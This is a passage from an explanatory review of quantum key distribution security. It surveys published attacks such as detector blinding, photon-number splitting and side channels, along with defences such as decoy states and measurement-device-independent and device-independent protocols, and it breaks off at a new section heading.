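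They also turned the lamp up until it blinded the detector. A legitimate photon could then have no effect, so any click had to come from a manipulated signal. In test periods of 200 millionths of a second, the normal detector clicked 8 times in 7,608 periods, while the manipulated one clicked in 7,655 of 7,658. They say the method requires no assumption about how the attack works, and it is certainly less tied to one mechanism than the patch was. But it does assume that Eve can neither control the lamp nor learn when it will be on. It also only raises an alarm, after which Alice and Bob have to discard the key.

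All these defences try to keep the detector trustworthy. Another class of protocols, called measurement-device-independent, stays secure even if Eve runs the detectors.

### Developments since 2025

Melkonian and colleagues revisited the idea of varying the efficiency and found that it can work against pulsed blinding. They varied the height of the gate voltage, whereas the Waterloo team had changed the underlying supply. Under steady blinding light, the method failed as before. Under pulsed light, a flash had to be about twenty times stronger to cause a click at the lower setting than at the normal one.

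A flash strong enough to trigger a detector at the lower setting is so strong that, at the normal setting, even half of it triggers one. If Eve sends such a flash when Bob is using the normal setting and a different basis from hers, both of his detectors click at once. Bob can count these double clicks, estimate how many bits Eve has forced and use privacy amplification to remove her information. In a simulated system with 100 kilometres of fibre, Eve could compromise at most about a third of the key before the double clicks revealed the attack.

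This does more than raise an alarm, because Alice and Bob can still extract a key during an attack. But it works only if a current monitor rules out steady blinding light, so the guarantee also depends on that monitor and its threshold. The measurements also used fixed voltages, whereas a real system would have to switch them at random. Given what happened to the previous version, an independent test would be more useful than further simulation.

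Blinding has meanwhile spread to continuous-variable QKD, a different family of systems that encodes information in the amplitude and phase of weak light. Bob measures these with fast versions of ordinary telecommunications detectors instead of counting photons. Alice and Bob estimate Eve's knowledge from excess noise, as they would from the error rate in a photon-counting system. The proofs assume that the detector's output is proportional to its input, so here Bob needs the detector to operate linearly. Eve's bright light pushes the detector to the limit of its range, where different inputs produce the same output and the noise seems to shrink.

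Pereira, Pezelj and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of a coherent detector blinding attack*, blinded a complete coherent receiver and hid excess noise of about 2.5 times the light's unavoidable quantum noise. The experiment had no transmitter and used an artificial noise source in place of Eve's measurements. It therefore showed that Eve could conceal an attack that adds this much noise, but the researchers did not steal a key.

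Single-photon detectors have another property that the device models leave out. *Energy-time attack on detectors in quantum key distribution* (Zaitsev, Bizin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which detectors from the Russian company QRate clicked earlier when the incoming pulse was stronger. The shift was more than two billionths of a second, enough to move a click from one bit's time slot to the next. According to the paper, neither the security proofs nor the current certification standards take this into account.

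They propose two attacks that use the effect, though neither has been demonstrated yet. One targets a system with the recommended defences, including a receiver that randomly swaps which detector stands for 0 and which for 1. Engineers use this swap to counter differences in detector efficiency, which the time-shift attack exploits. Eve arranges the timing so that Bob's software keeps only clicks that come from one detector and agree with her bit. Without the swap, she could force only one of the two bit values, and the attack would probably fail. QRate has since changed its prototype to assign a random bit to the clicks that this attack would exploit. Zaitsev and colleagues, one of whom works for QRate, caution that the change may not stop other attacks based on the same effect.

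## What else did the security models leave out?

The attacks on detectors broke the assumption that Bob's detectors respond only to the signals the protocol describes. Other assumptions about equipment have failed too. *Implementation security in quantum key distribution* (Zapatero, Navarrete and Curty, 2023) uses the term "implementation security" for the general problem of how hard it is for real systems to meet the proofs' requirements. Some sources send more photons than they should. Some devices leak information through routes the proofs ignore, and others change after somebody has measured them.

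### Pulses with more than one photon

Single photons are hard to produce, and the weak laser pulses in most early experiments contained about a tenth of a photon on average. Most such pulses are empty, some contain one photon and a few contain more. The numbers follow the Poisson distribution, in which a pulse with mean μ contains n photons with probability

p(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

For μ = 0.1, 90.5% of the pulses are empty, 9.05% contain one photon and 0.47% contain two or more. So about 4.9% of the non-empty pulses contain at least two photons. *Quantum Cryptography with Coherent States*, from 1995, already gave the figure as one in twenty and warned that it could not always be neglected.

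The second photon has the same polarization as the first, so Alice is supplying the copy that quantum mechanics prevents Eve from making. In *Security Aspects of Practical Quantum Cryptography*, Brassard, Lütkenhaus and colleagues described how Eve could use it in an attack called photon-number splitting. She counts the photons in each pulse without measuring their polarization, which quantum mechanics allows. If there are two or more, she stores one and sends the rest to Bob. After Alice and Bob announce their bases, she measures her photon in the right one, which tells her the bit with certainty and causes no errors.

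If Eve did nothing else, she would learn about 5% of the bits, and privacy amplification could remove that. But Alice and Bob expect to lose most of their signals, so Eve can block the single-photon pulses and deliver the multi-photon pulses over a line that loses less light than theirs. In an example that Brassard and colleagues based on a published experiment, the optical components lose about two thirds of the light and Bob's detectors register 11% of the photons that reach them. If Alice sends 100,000 pulses, Bob expects about 350 detections even with no fibre between them. About 470 of the pulses contain two or more photons, so Eve can supply all of Bob's detections from those, block everything else and know the whole key.

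This calculation assumes that Eve can make Bob's detectors register every pulse she sends, which the researchers called reasonable but somewhat conservative. Even if she can't, she learns everything once the fibre is about 21 kilometres long. If she can, Alice could reach further by using much fainter pulses, but only to about 24 kilometres. Both distances are upper limits, so a shorter link may still be insecure.

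Bob could try to detect the attack by checking how many photons arrive at once. In *Quantum key distribution with realistic states*, Lütkenhaus showed that Eve can adjust the attack so that Bob sees the same photon numbers as he would with an ordinary lossy fibre. *The Security of Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2008) concludes more generally that data can fit a model of the line even if the model is wrong. In these systems, Alice and Bob would see the same data whether Eve was using a photon-number-splitting attack or merely collecting a fixed share of the light.

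Photon-number splitting is far harder to carry out than detector blinding, because Eve has to count photons without disturbing them and then store them. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) contrasts it with blinding, which needs only inexpensive hardware, but credits photon-number splitting with a fundamental role in the theory. A security proof has to cover every attack that physics allows, however difficult. Alfassi and colleagues write that the attack showed all QKD experiments up to about 2000 to be insecure, in the sense that the keys had no guarantee, whether or not anyone could have read them at the time.

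### How decoy states repaired the proof

Theorists first accounted for weak laser pulses by assuming the worst case, in which every pulse with more than one photon reaches Bob and Eve knows its bit. This assumption is safe, but it forces Alice to dim her laser in proportion to the share of light that gets through, so that multi-photon pulses stay rarer than Bob's detections. The key rate is then proportional to the square of that share. If one photon in a thousand gets through, Alice and Bob get on the order of one secret bit per million pulses.

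Lo, Ma and Chen, in *Decoy State Quantum Key Distribution*, found a much better method by giving a rigorous analysis of an idea that W.-Y. Hwang had proposed in 2003. Alice varies the brightness of her pulses at random. She uses one brightness for the key, and the other pulses, called decoys, serve only to detect Eve. Eve can count the photons in a pulse, but a two-photon pulse looks the same to her whichever brightness Alice chose. The probability that Bob detects a pulse with n photons, called the yield Yₙ, must therefore be the same for decoys and key pulses. At brightness μ, Bob's detection rate is

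Q(μ) = Y₀ p(0) + Y₁ p(1) + Y₂ p(2) + …

Alice knows the probabilities p(n) for each brightness, and Bob measures Q. Each brightness gives them another equation in the same unknown yields, so they can work out how many of Bob's detections came from single photons.

Suppose the key pulses contain 0.5 photons on average, the decoys contain 0.1, and 1% of all photons reach Bob and trigger a detector. Without an attack, Bob detects about 0.5% of the key pulses and 0.1% of the decoys. Now suppose Eve blocks every single-photon pulse and forwards just enough of the others that Bob still detects 0.5% of the key pulses. Pulses with more than one photon are much rarer among the decoys, so Bob detects at most about 0.03% of the decoys instead of the expected 0.1%, which reveals the attack.

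Alice and Bob can analyse the errors in the same way. The share of bits they can keep becomes

r = Ω[1 − h(e₁)] − h(E)

where E is the overall error rate, Ω is the share of Bob's detections that came from single-photon pulses, and e₁ is the error rate in those detections. With a perfect source, Ω is 1 and the two error rates are equal, which gives the earlier formula 1 − 2h(e). With key pulses of 0.5 photons on an undisturbed line, Ω is about 0.61. At an error rate of 3%, Alice and Bob can then keep about 29% of their bits, against 61% with a perfect source.

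They more than make up for this by using brighter pulses. The best average is about half a photon per pulse, five times what experimenters had typically chosen. The key rate then falls in proportion to the transmitted light instead of its square. For one well-known experiment, Lo and colleagues calculated that the maximum secure distance would rise from about 30 kilometres to over 140 with essentially the same hardware.

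Decoy states have a sounder basis than the patch for Clavis2. The patch was designed to detect a sign of one attack, whereas decoys measure the quantity the proof depends on, regardless of what Eve does to the line. But they add assumptions about Alice's transmitter. The decoys must match the key pulses in everything except brightness, including wavelength and timing, and the phase of the light wave must be random from pulse to pulse. If dimming the laser also makes the pulse leave slightly later, Eve can tell decoys from key pulses, and the equations no longer have the same unknowns.

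### What the equipment gives away

The proofs assume that nothing leaves the two laboratories except what the protocol sends out. Zhao and colleagues recall that the equipment in the first QKD experiment made different noises for different polarizations, so the experiment was not secure against an eavesdropper who could hear it.

Eve can still learn a quieter transmitter's settings by shining light into it, which is called a Trojan-horse attack. Alice often sets the polarization with a modulator, a component that alters the light passing through it according to a voltage. If Eve's light passes through the modulator and reflects back out, it carries information about the setting. She doesn't disturb Alice's own photons, so she causes no errors. Researchers are still studying the problem in new designs, for example in *Countermeasures for Trojan-Horse Attacks on self-compensating all-fiber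 polarization modulator* (2025).

The obvious defence is a component that lets light out but not in. *Quantum Cryptography*, a 2008 review, called this a simple countermeasure but warned that Trojan-horse light could defeat a countermeasure to another attack. Bob can randomly swap the roles of his detectors to stop time-shift attacks, but the modulator setting that controls the swap must then stay secret, and Eve may be able to read it by shining light into his receiver. Engineers therefore have to assess countermeasures together. No component blocks light perfectly, so the proof also has to allow for some reflection, and somebody has to measure how much there is.

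Other leaks occur because Alice and Bob publish the information themselves. In many systems that use entangled photons, Bob announces when he detected each photon so that Alice can match it with hers. Lamas-Linares and Kurtsiefer (2007), in *Breaking a quantum key distribution system through a timing side channel*, investigated whether these times revealed the bits. Their receiver had four detectors, one for each combination of basis and bit. They sent very short laser pulses into the receiver and recorded how long each detector took to respond. The light paths differed by less than a millimetre, but the slowest detector responded about 240 trillionths of a second after the fastest. They suggested that a few centimetres of extra circuit board and electrical differences between the diodes could explain the delay.

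The response times overlapped, so one announced time gave Eve only a slight hint about one bit. With the assignment of detectors to bits that suited her best, the hints gave her an average of 3.8% of the information in the key. If the delay had been 500 trillionths of a second, she would have had more than 25%. Experimenters would easily have missed such a delay, because they typically accepted any pair of photons arriving within 1 to 20 billionths of a second of each other. Lamas-Linares and Kurtsiefer measured the detectors and calculated what an eavesdropper could learn, but did not intercept a key, despite the title of their paper.

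This leak is easy to repair once somebody knows about it. Equalizing the delays reduced it to about 0.3%, which privacy amplification can remove. The leak was still strong when the announced times were rounded as coarsely as the spread of the response times, and *Cryptographic Security Concerns on Timestamp Sharing via Public Channel* (2022) concludes that coarser rounding is not a sufficient precaution. A typical BB84 receiver avoids the problem by checking only whether a photon arrived in the right time slot. But if Alice uses a separate laser for each polarization, the lasers may differ in timing instead.

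### Radio emissions

Eve may not need access to the fibre or the public messages. In *Deep-Learning-Based Radio-Frequency Side-Channel Attack on Quantum Key Distribution*, Baliuka, Stöcker and colleagues (2023) recorded radio-frequency emissions from a BB84 transmitter that they had built themselves. A programmable chip switched four small lasers, one for each polarization, 100 million times a second. The researchers held a magnetic probe over the circuit board and trained a small neural network to identify each polarization from five pulses of signal. Training used 140,000 pulses with known polarizations and took a few minutes on a laptop. They then tested the network on new random sequences of 20,000 pulses. Close to the board, it was right about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

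The researchers trained and tested the network on the same transmitter, with the probe in the same place, whereas a real attacker would have to train it on a copy. Getting a probe within a few centimetres of a working transmitter would also be difficult. With an antenna about 2.5 metres away, in an office full of Wi-Fi and mobile phone signals, the researchers could tell whether the transmitter was sending a key. Their map of the board is more useful to a designer. The voltage regulator's strong emissions were unrelated to the polarizations, while the programmable chip's emissions revealed them almost completely, so an engineer who measured only the strength of the emissions might have shielded the wrong part.

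QuDef's *Information Leakage Through Electromagnetic Radiation*, an entry in an online catalogue of attacks on QKD, reports that a later version of the board reduced the range of the attack from 9 centimetres to 5, and that a few millimetres of metal shielding reduced the network to guessing. It also describes a 2026 follow-up in which Mikio Fujiwara and colleagues found emissions that depended on Alice's signals in a real prototype. These came from the digital control circuits. The circuits driving the modulators leaked less because their design was highly symmetric. The secrecy of the key also depends partly on keeping the shielded rack closed. Closing its door weakened the emissions by 21 decibels on average, a factor of about 130 in power, and left only the clock signal above the noise.

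Securing the optical channel does not prevent leaks through power consumption. *Power-consumption Backdoor in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) points out that research on physical weaknesses has concentrated on the optical channel, although power analysis is a well-established way to attack ordinary cryptographic devices. Commercial QKD transmitters may have the same weaknesses as the laboratory ones, but there is little evidence. A project description from NAISS (2026), Sweden's academic supercomputing organization, calls their radio emissions "less well understood" than optical leaks and proposes to look for them with deep learning.

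If Alice and Bob know the size of a leak, they can shorten the key to allow for it. QuDef summarizes a 2019 analysis by Sergei Molotkov and colleagues, in which Eve reads each bit from the emissions and is wrong with probability p. If she does nothing else, a fraction h(p) of the key remains secret. Alice and Bob lose about 3% of the key if she is wrong 40% of the time, and 92% if she is wrong 1% of the time. Engineers have to measure p for each implementation, and a more sensitive antenna or a better neural network may later lower it. Bernstein's objection that no laboratory is perfectly shielded therefore has some practical force, even if Ferradini and colleagues are right that physics doesn't forbid shielding.

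### Measurements that go out of date

Engineers can measure the brightness of Alice's pulses, or how well her transmitter blocks incoming light, before they deliver the transmitter. But the proof depends on what these values are while Alice and Bob are producing a key, and Eve can change them after delivery by sending light through the optical fibre into the equipment.

One attack damages a component with a powerful laser. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Spectral Side Channels Threaten Quantum Key Distribution, Achieving 66.9% Attack Success Rate* describes tests on six filters that separate light by wavelength, all made for the same wavelength. The laser significantly changed which wavelengths some of them passed or blocked. Filters like these can help keep Eve's light out of a transmitter, so damaging one could make a Trojan-horse attack easier. Because only some of the filters changed, one filter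 passing the test is weak evidence that another would.

Eve may also be able to alter a modulator with very faint light. In some materials, light changes the refractive index, an effect called photorefraction. Many modulators work by controlling the refractive index with a voltage, so the same voltage has a different effect afterwards. Daily Security Review's *Quantum Key Distribution Faces Real-World Cybersecurity Risks* reports that 3 billionths of a watt of injected light was enough to interfere with BB84 systems unnoticed. A typical laser pointer is about 300,000 times stronger. Researchers also used the effect to recover most of the key from a measurement-device-independent system, which removes the need to trust the detectors but not the light sources.

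A change in brightness can undermine even decoy states. Suppose all of Alice's pulses, including the decoys, become twice as bright as her calibration indicates, while the fraction of light that reaches Bob halves. Bob's detection rates stay the same, so the decoys don't expose the change. Alice and Bob still believe that 61% of his detections come from single photons, but the true figure is 37%. At an error rate of 3%, they keep 29% of their bits, although the formula would allow only 10% if they used the true brightness.

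Ordinary ageing is easier to deal with, because engineers can measure how fast a component drifts and leave a margin. Those measurements don't help much against Eve, who can choose the change that suits her and may use light that nobody has tried on the component before. A single calibration supports a lasting guarantee only if no light she can send will alter the device. That is a claim about materials, which a proof about quantum information cannot establish. The alternative is to keep measuring the device during operation, as Shen and Kurtsiefer did when they used their hidden lamp to check a detector. The guarantee then also depends on the measuring device, which Eve may be able to reach too.

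### The German survey of attacks

By 2023, enough attacks had been published that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned a survey of them, *Implementation Attacks against QKD Systems* (2023), which appeared that December. According to the agency's announcement, *A Study on Implementation Attacks against QKD Systems*, the survey covers all then known implementation attacks specific to QKD. That scope excludes ordinary break-ins to the computers that run the equipment.

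According to a summary in Quantum Computing Report (2024), a trade publication, the survey reviewed more than 300 papers and identified 49 possible attack paths, 9 vulnerabilities and 18 potential countermeasures. It rated 26 of the attack paths "moderate" and 13 "high", which leaves 10 rated "basic" or "beyond high". A higher rating means the attack is harder to carry out, given the time, money, expertise and equipment it requires. Most of the attacks require a proficient to expert attacker with specialized and sometimes custom-built equipment.

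Such ratings are useful because two attacks on the same flaw can require attackers with very different capabilities. The 2020 paper on attack ratings compared two ways of overloading a receiver for continuous-variable QKD and found one considerably simpler. Alfassi and colleagues similarly distinguish a vulnerability, an imperfection in the device, from an exploit, a worked-out way of using it. One vulnerability can have several exploits, which may be why the survey lists so many more attack paths than vulnerabilities.

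The counts do not measure how secure a given system is. They cover published attacks, so they partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study, and nobody can rate the difficulty of an attack that nobody has thought of. The 18 countermeasures also may not all work. In its announcement, BSI called for more research into whether countermeasures work and more practical experience in carrying out attacks. Tobias Hemmert of BSI repeated both points in a talk, *QKD security from BSI's perspective* (2024), and added the search for further attacks and the conventional IT security of the devices. Huang and colleagues' tests on Clavis2 show why countermeasures need to be checked. A list compiled before those tests would have included the company's patch as a countermeasure.

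Alfassi and colleagues propose looking for flaws that are not on any list by sending unusual states of light into a QKD receiver. Software testers often do something similar, called fuzzing, when they feed a program unusual inputs to see whether it malfunctions. According to the paper's analysis, this method would have revealed the bright-light attack even to someone who knew very little about the device.

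### From theory to live networks

Published attacks differ greatly in how much their authors carried out. In the table, a "product" is a system that a company sold.

| Attack | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photon-number splitting (Brassard and colleagues) | Theory | Eve could know the whole key in several existing experiments |
| Timing in public messages (Lamas-Linares and Kurtsiefer) | Laboratory measurement and calculation | 3.8% of the key's information leaks |
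| Radio emissions (Baliuka and colleagues) | Laboratory attack on a home-built transmitter | About 99% of polarizations identified at close range |
| Time shift (Zhao and colleagues) | Attack on a modified product | Partial information about the key |
| Blinding after the patch (Huang and colleagues) | Laboratory test of a product | Control of the detectors, no key stolen |
| Blinding in Singapore (Gerhardt and colleagues) | Complete attack on an installed research link | The whole key |

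The Singapore experiment is the closest of these to an attack on a live network, but the link belonged to researchers and carried no customer's secrets. *SQOUT* (2025), a framework for analysing threats to QKD, reports that the US National Security Agency cites hardware flaws that researchers exploited in the laboratory. The agency also warns that attackers could shut down a link by setting off its eavesdropping alarm, and that insiders could compromise the trusted relays, the stations that pass keys along a long network.

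None of this is evidence that a criminal or a government has stolen a QKD key by such methods, but that absence of evidence is only weak evidence that nobody has. Recording radio emissions leaves no trace in the error rate, and QuDef says that operators have no reliable way to detect it. A thief may also have easier options than attacking the optics. For example, an insider at a trusted relay can copy the keys that pass through it without knowing any quantum mechanics.

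## Can a different protocol do without trusted devices?

Alice and Bob can use a protocol whose security proof assumes less about their equipment, instead of trying to make the equipment meet stronger assumptions. Measurement-device-independent QKD makes no assumptions about the detectors. Device-independent QKD makes almost none about the detectors or the light sources, but it is extremely slow.

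### An untrusted station in the middle

In *Measurement device independent quantum key distribution*, Lo, Curty and Qi (2011) proposed that Alice and Bob both send light to a third party, Charlie, who runs a station between them. Alice and Bob each encode random bits in weak laser pulses, using the BB84 bases and decoy states. Charlie combines each pair of pulses on a beam splitter and records which of four detectors click. He announces which pairs produced one of two useful patterns of clicks, and which pattern it was. Alice and Bob then keep those for which they used the same basis.

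In the rectilinear basis, both patterns mean Alice's and Bob's bits are opposite, so Bob flips his. In the diagonal basis, one pattern means the bits are opposite and the other means they are equal. The announcement therefore reveals whether the bits are equal or opposite, but not their values. If they are opposite, Alice could have 0 and Bob 1, or the reverse.

Suppose Charlie is dishonest and measures every photon in the rectilinear basis to learn the bits. He can still announce the correct relation whenever Alice and Bob both used that basis. But he learns nothing about the bits they encoded in the diagonal basis, so Alice and Bob find that half of his announcements about those bits are wrong. In the version that Lo and colleagues analysed, Alice and Bob take the key from the rectilinear basis and use the diagonal basis only to test Charlie.

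The proof uses imaginary entangled pairs, much as Shor and Preskill's does. Alice and Bob could each have prepared such a pair, sent one photon to Charlie, and kept the other in their own laboratory to measure after his announcement. The error rates on the photons they kept limit what anybody else can know about the key, whatever Charlie did.

No attack on the detectors can defeat this proof, because it already allows Eve to build the station, run it and announce whatever she likes. Detector blinding, time-shift attacks and detector flaws that nobody has discovered yet would only give her control she already has.

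The proof still requires Alice's and Bob's light sources to emit the right states, and there are now two transmitters to protect instead of one. Lo and colleagues were too optimistic in considering this a minor drawback. Alice and Bob can test samples of their pulses in a protected laboratory, and the proof can allow for known imperfections, but Eve can alter a transmitter after the test, as she does in the photorefraction attack.

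The protocol works with ordinary lasers and inefficient detectors. Lo and colleagues calculated that it would still work if only one photon in 10,000 survived the journey, which corresponds to about 200 kilometres of fibre. *Measurement device independent quantum key distribution over 404 km optical fibre* (2016) reports an experiment at about twice that distance. One drawback is that Charlie must detect two photons at once. If his station registers 14.5% of the photons that reach it, as in the 2011 simulation, it registers both photons of a pair only about 2% of the time. The two lasers must also produce photons that are indistinguishable apart from their polarization, which takes careful engineering.

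### The CHSH test

To remove the assumptions about sources as well, Alice and Bob need a test that works even if Eve made all their quantum devices. Checking the error rate, as in BB84, is not enough. In a version of BB84 where Alice and Bob each measure one photon of an entangled pair, Eve could load both measuring devices with the same list of random bits, two for each round. Each device would output the first bit for the rectilinear basis and the second for the diagonal one. Alice and Bob would find no errors when their bases match, but Eve would know the whole key. *Device-independent quantum key distribution secure against collective attacks* (2009) therefore gives BB84 a key rate of zero when the devices are untrusted.

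The CHSH test, named after the initials of its four inventors, can rule out such lists. In each test round, Alice picks one of two settings at random, A₁ or A₂, and Bob picks B₁ or B₂. Each device then outputs +1 or −1. For each combination of settings, they calculate the correlation E, which is the share of rounds in which the outputs agree minus the share in which they differ. The score is

S = E(A₁,B₁) + E(A₁,B₂) + E(A₂,B₁) − E(A₂,B₂)

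Suppose the outputs come from lists. For each round, the lists contain four values, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, one for each setting. The round's contribution to the score is then

a₁(b₁ + b₂) + a₂(b₁ − b₂)

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero, and if they differ, the first is zero. The other bracket is 2 or −2, so the total is always 2 or −2, and the average cannot exceed 2. Measurements on entangled particles can exceed this limit. With the best settings, three of the correlations are about 0.71 and the fourth is about −0.71, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83, which is the highest value quantum theory allows.

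*Device-independent security of quantum cryptography against collective attacks* (Acín, Brunner and colleagues, 2007) explains why this limits Eve's knowledge. If she knew all the outputs, her record would be a list of the kind just described, and S could not exceed 2. So if S is above 2, there are outputs she doesn't know, whatever is inside the devices. At 2.83, the devices must be measuring maximally entangled particles, and she knows nothing about the outputs.

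For scores in between, Acín and colleagues proved that Alice and Bob can extract secret bits at the rate

r = 1 − h(Q) − h((1 + √((S/2)² − 1))/2)

per round that they use for the key, in the limit of a very long run. Here Q is the error rate in those rounds, and h is the same function as in the BB84 formula. The last deduction, for privacy amplification, now depends on S alone. It is 1 when S is 2, which leaves no key, and 0 when S is 2.83.

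Suppose S is 2.6 and Q is 3%. Then (S/2)² − 1 is 0.69, its square root is about 0.83, and the fraction in the last term is about 0.915. The deductions are 0.19 and 0.42, so r is about 0.39. Out of 100,000 bits, Alice and Bob keep about 39,000, compared with 61,000 for ideal BB84 at the same error rate. The protocol also tolerates less noise than BB84. With a common type of noise that lowers S as it raises Q, the key rate reaches zero at an error rate of 7.1%, compared with 11% for BB84.

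This proof covers only collective attacks, in which Eve attacks every round in the same way and the devices keep no memory of earlier rounds. Later proofs removed that restriction by using the entropy accumulation theorem, which guarantees nearly as much secrecy per round as under collective attacks. The difference shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

### The problem of missing photons

In BB84, Alice and Bob ignore lost photons, but they cannot do so safely with untrusted devices. Devices that work from lists could fake a high score by producing an output only when the settings suit the list, and Alice and Bob would discard the other rounds. Physicists call this the detection loophole. Eve did something similar with blinded detectors, which clicked only when Bob's basis matched hers. To close the loophole, Alice and Bob must treat a missing click as an output, which lowers S and causes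 errors.

The basic protocol therefore works only if each device detects at least 92.4% of the photons, according to the review *The future of secure communications* (2025). In ordinary QKD, Bob may detect 1% of the photons.

In *Photonic verification of device-independent quantum key distribution against collective attacks* (2021), Liu, Zhang and colleagues lowered the requirement to about 86% by discarding some outputs at random and adding noise to others. Their equipment detected 87.5% of the photons, and its correlations were just strong enough for a positive key rate over 220 metres of fibre. They did not produce a key, and they changed the settings on a schedule instead of at random. By their estimate, random switching would lose about another 1% and leave the system barely at the threshold.

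Using single atoms can avoid the problem. An atom in each laboratory emits a photon that is entangled with it, and the two photons meet at a station like Charlie's. A successful measurement there leaves the distant atoms entangled with each other. Alice and Bob choose their settings and measure the atoms only after this success, and measuring an atom almost always gives a result. Lost photons make them wait longer but do not lower the score.

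### From two metres to a hundred kilometres

In *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*, Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues (2021) produced the first device-independent key, using two strontium ions (electrically charged atoms) about two metres apart in Oxford. Their proof covers general attacks, with an ε of 10⁻¹⁰. Alice and Bob needed to share 1.2 million secret bits at the start, but the protocol used up only 256 and the rest could be reused.

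At about the same time, Zhang, van Leent and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental device-independent quantum key distribution between distant users*, entangled rubidium atoms in two Munich laboratories 400 metres apart, producing about one pair every 82 seconds. The error rate was 7.8%, just below the 8.2% limit of their improved protocol. They estimated that a very long run would yield 0.07 secret bits per pair, but the 3,342 pairs they collected were too few to extract a key.

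Three experiments from 2026 used much longer fibres. In *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted each photon to a wavelength that fibre absorbs less. Over 11 kilometres, this raises the share of photons that survive from about 0.05% to 44%. They also used a method that entangles the atoms when one photon reaches the station, instead of two. In *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined similar techniques with calcium ions. In *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km*, Meiers, Haen and colleagues (2026) used an ion at only one end and measured the photon directly at the other.

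| Experiment | Fibre | Running time | Pairs | S | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadlinger and colleagues | 3.5 m | 7.9 hours | 1.5 million | 2.68 in a separate test | 95,628 bits, after subtracting those used up |
| Zhang and colleagues | 700 m | 75 hours | 3,342 | 2.58 | None |
| Lu and colleagues | 11 km | 624 hours | 1.2 million | 2.61 | About 135,300 bits extractable |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 10 km | 386 hours | 405,145 | 2.58 | 1,917 bits |
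| Meiers and colleagues | 25 km | About 4 days | 10,908 | 2.75 | None |

The two teams with ten-kilometre links also tested about 100 kilometres of fibre. They found correlations strong enough for a positive key rate in a run of unlimited length, but did not obtain a key at that distance.

Short runs yield fewer secret bits per pair because Alice and Bob must allow for the possibility that a high score was partly luck. In the 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the formula gives about 0.33 secret bits per pair for an unlimited run, but the actual run yielded about 0.005. Lu and colleagues collected three times as many pairs and used a newer analysis, which helped them reach 0.112. They also accepted an ε of 10⁻⁵, a one-in-100,000 chance of failure. With an ε of 10⁻¹⁵, they would have kept about 0.075 bits per pair.

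All three experiments from 2026 used fibre on spools, and Lu and colleagues had both atoms and the middle station in one laboratory. The 400 metres in Munich is still the greatest physical separation among these experiments.

Meiers and colleagues explicitly do not claim device-independent security, because they used the same data to choose their analysis and to evaluate it. They also discarded 62% of their trials because the ion was not in one of the expected states. These failures were equally common at all settings. That is reassuring if the equipment can be trusted, but Eve's devices could fail selectively and still fail equally often at every setting.

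### What Alice and Bob still have to trust

"Device-independent" refers only to the quantum devices. The protocol drops ordinary QKD's two assumptions about sources and detectors. Nadlinger and colleagues still rely on quantum theory, sealed laboratories, private random settings, trustworthy ordinary computers and authenticated messages.

If Eve's devices could predict the settings or send them to each other, they could produce any score up to 4. The Oxford team took its random numbers from a commercial ID Quantique generator and ran standard statistical tests on them. These tests can detect bias but can't rule out that someone else has a copy of the numbers.

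Isolation is harder to achieve. A high score shows that Eve did not know the outputs when the devices produced them, but not that the outputs stayed secret afterwards. An antenna could pick up radio emissions from Alice's electronics without changing S. Putting the laboratories far apart doesn't solve this, because a leaked signal can reach Eve later. Nadlinger and colleagues state that device-independent methods cannot verify isolation.

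In their own experiment, the optical fibre had to be open to the ion while the entanglement formed and closed while Alice and Bob measured. The team closed it by moving each ion three thousandths of a millimetre out of the focus of a lens, which cut the light entering the fibre by a factor of more than 10,000. They estimated that a photon still escaped in about one measurement round in 400, which could reveal at most 0.025 bits per round. Their key rate was 0.064 bits per round, so they could deduct the leak and still have a key, but it would shrink from about 96,000 bits to about 58,000. They suggest moving the ion further or adding a shutter, which engineers could check separately from the rest of the device.

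### Devices that remember old keys

In *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography*, Barrett, Colbeck and Kent (2012) raised a different objection. A malicious manufacturer could build devices that behave perfectly on the first day, store their outputs, and leak them when Alice and Bob use the devices again.

Alice's device could leak the key through messages that the protocol requires. Suppose Alice publishes one output in twenty so that Bob can calculate the score. On the second day, Eve hides instructions in the light she sends to Alice's device, along with the hash function that Alice and Bob announced on the first day. The device can then calculate the first day's key. In some rounds it outputs bits of that key instead of measurement results, and Eve reads the ones that Alice publishes. To leak 128 bits, the device has to replace about 2,560 outputs. In a run of a million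 rounds, this raises the error rate by only about 0.13 percentage points, which Alice and Bob would put down to noise.

Alice and Bob can stop this version of the attack by encrypting the published outputs with some of their existing key. But a device can also leak information through the date on which it first sabotages a run, since Eve may notice that Alice and Bob have no new key that day. A date within the next three years conveys only about ten bits. Barrett and his coauthors suggest using several isolated devices on each side and shortening the key enough that it stays secret even if one device's data leaks. They conjecture that this works for two people who exchange keys only with each other.

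They found no complete defence for someone who deals with several people. A merchant might use her device to receive Bob's credit card number one day and to exchange a key with another customer the next. If that customer is Eve, she is entitled to decrypt the test data and can read what the device has hidden there. Destroying devices after use would prevent this, but it would be very expensive.

*Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) calls it an open question whether a complete solution exists. It notes that measurement-device-independent QKD avoids the problem for detectors, because the proof assumes that Eve already has everything the middle station records. Nadlinger and colleagues allow their devices to remember earlier rounds of the same run, and claim that the key remains secure when combined with other protocols that use different devices. Their claim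 does not cover the case where Alice and Bob reuse the same devices.

Memory can also cause problems within a single run, even if the devices aren't malicious. *Memory effects in device-dependent and device-independent cryptography* (2023) points out that several proof techniques fail if one round slightly affects the next. Proofs for ordinary QKD usually assume that such effects don't occur.

The reuse attack requires a device that deliberately stores a key and hides it in later messages, which a badly designed detector will not do by accident. The objection is therefore much more serious for a buyer who suspects the manufacturer of spying than for one who worries about honest mistakes, such as those that made blinding possible. Barrett and colleagues stress that their attacks do not apply to devices that users can trust to have no memory. But the CHSH test was supposed to make such assumptions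 about the inside of the device unnecessary.

### Speed, distance and trust

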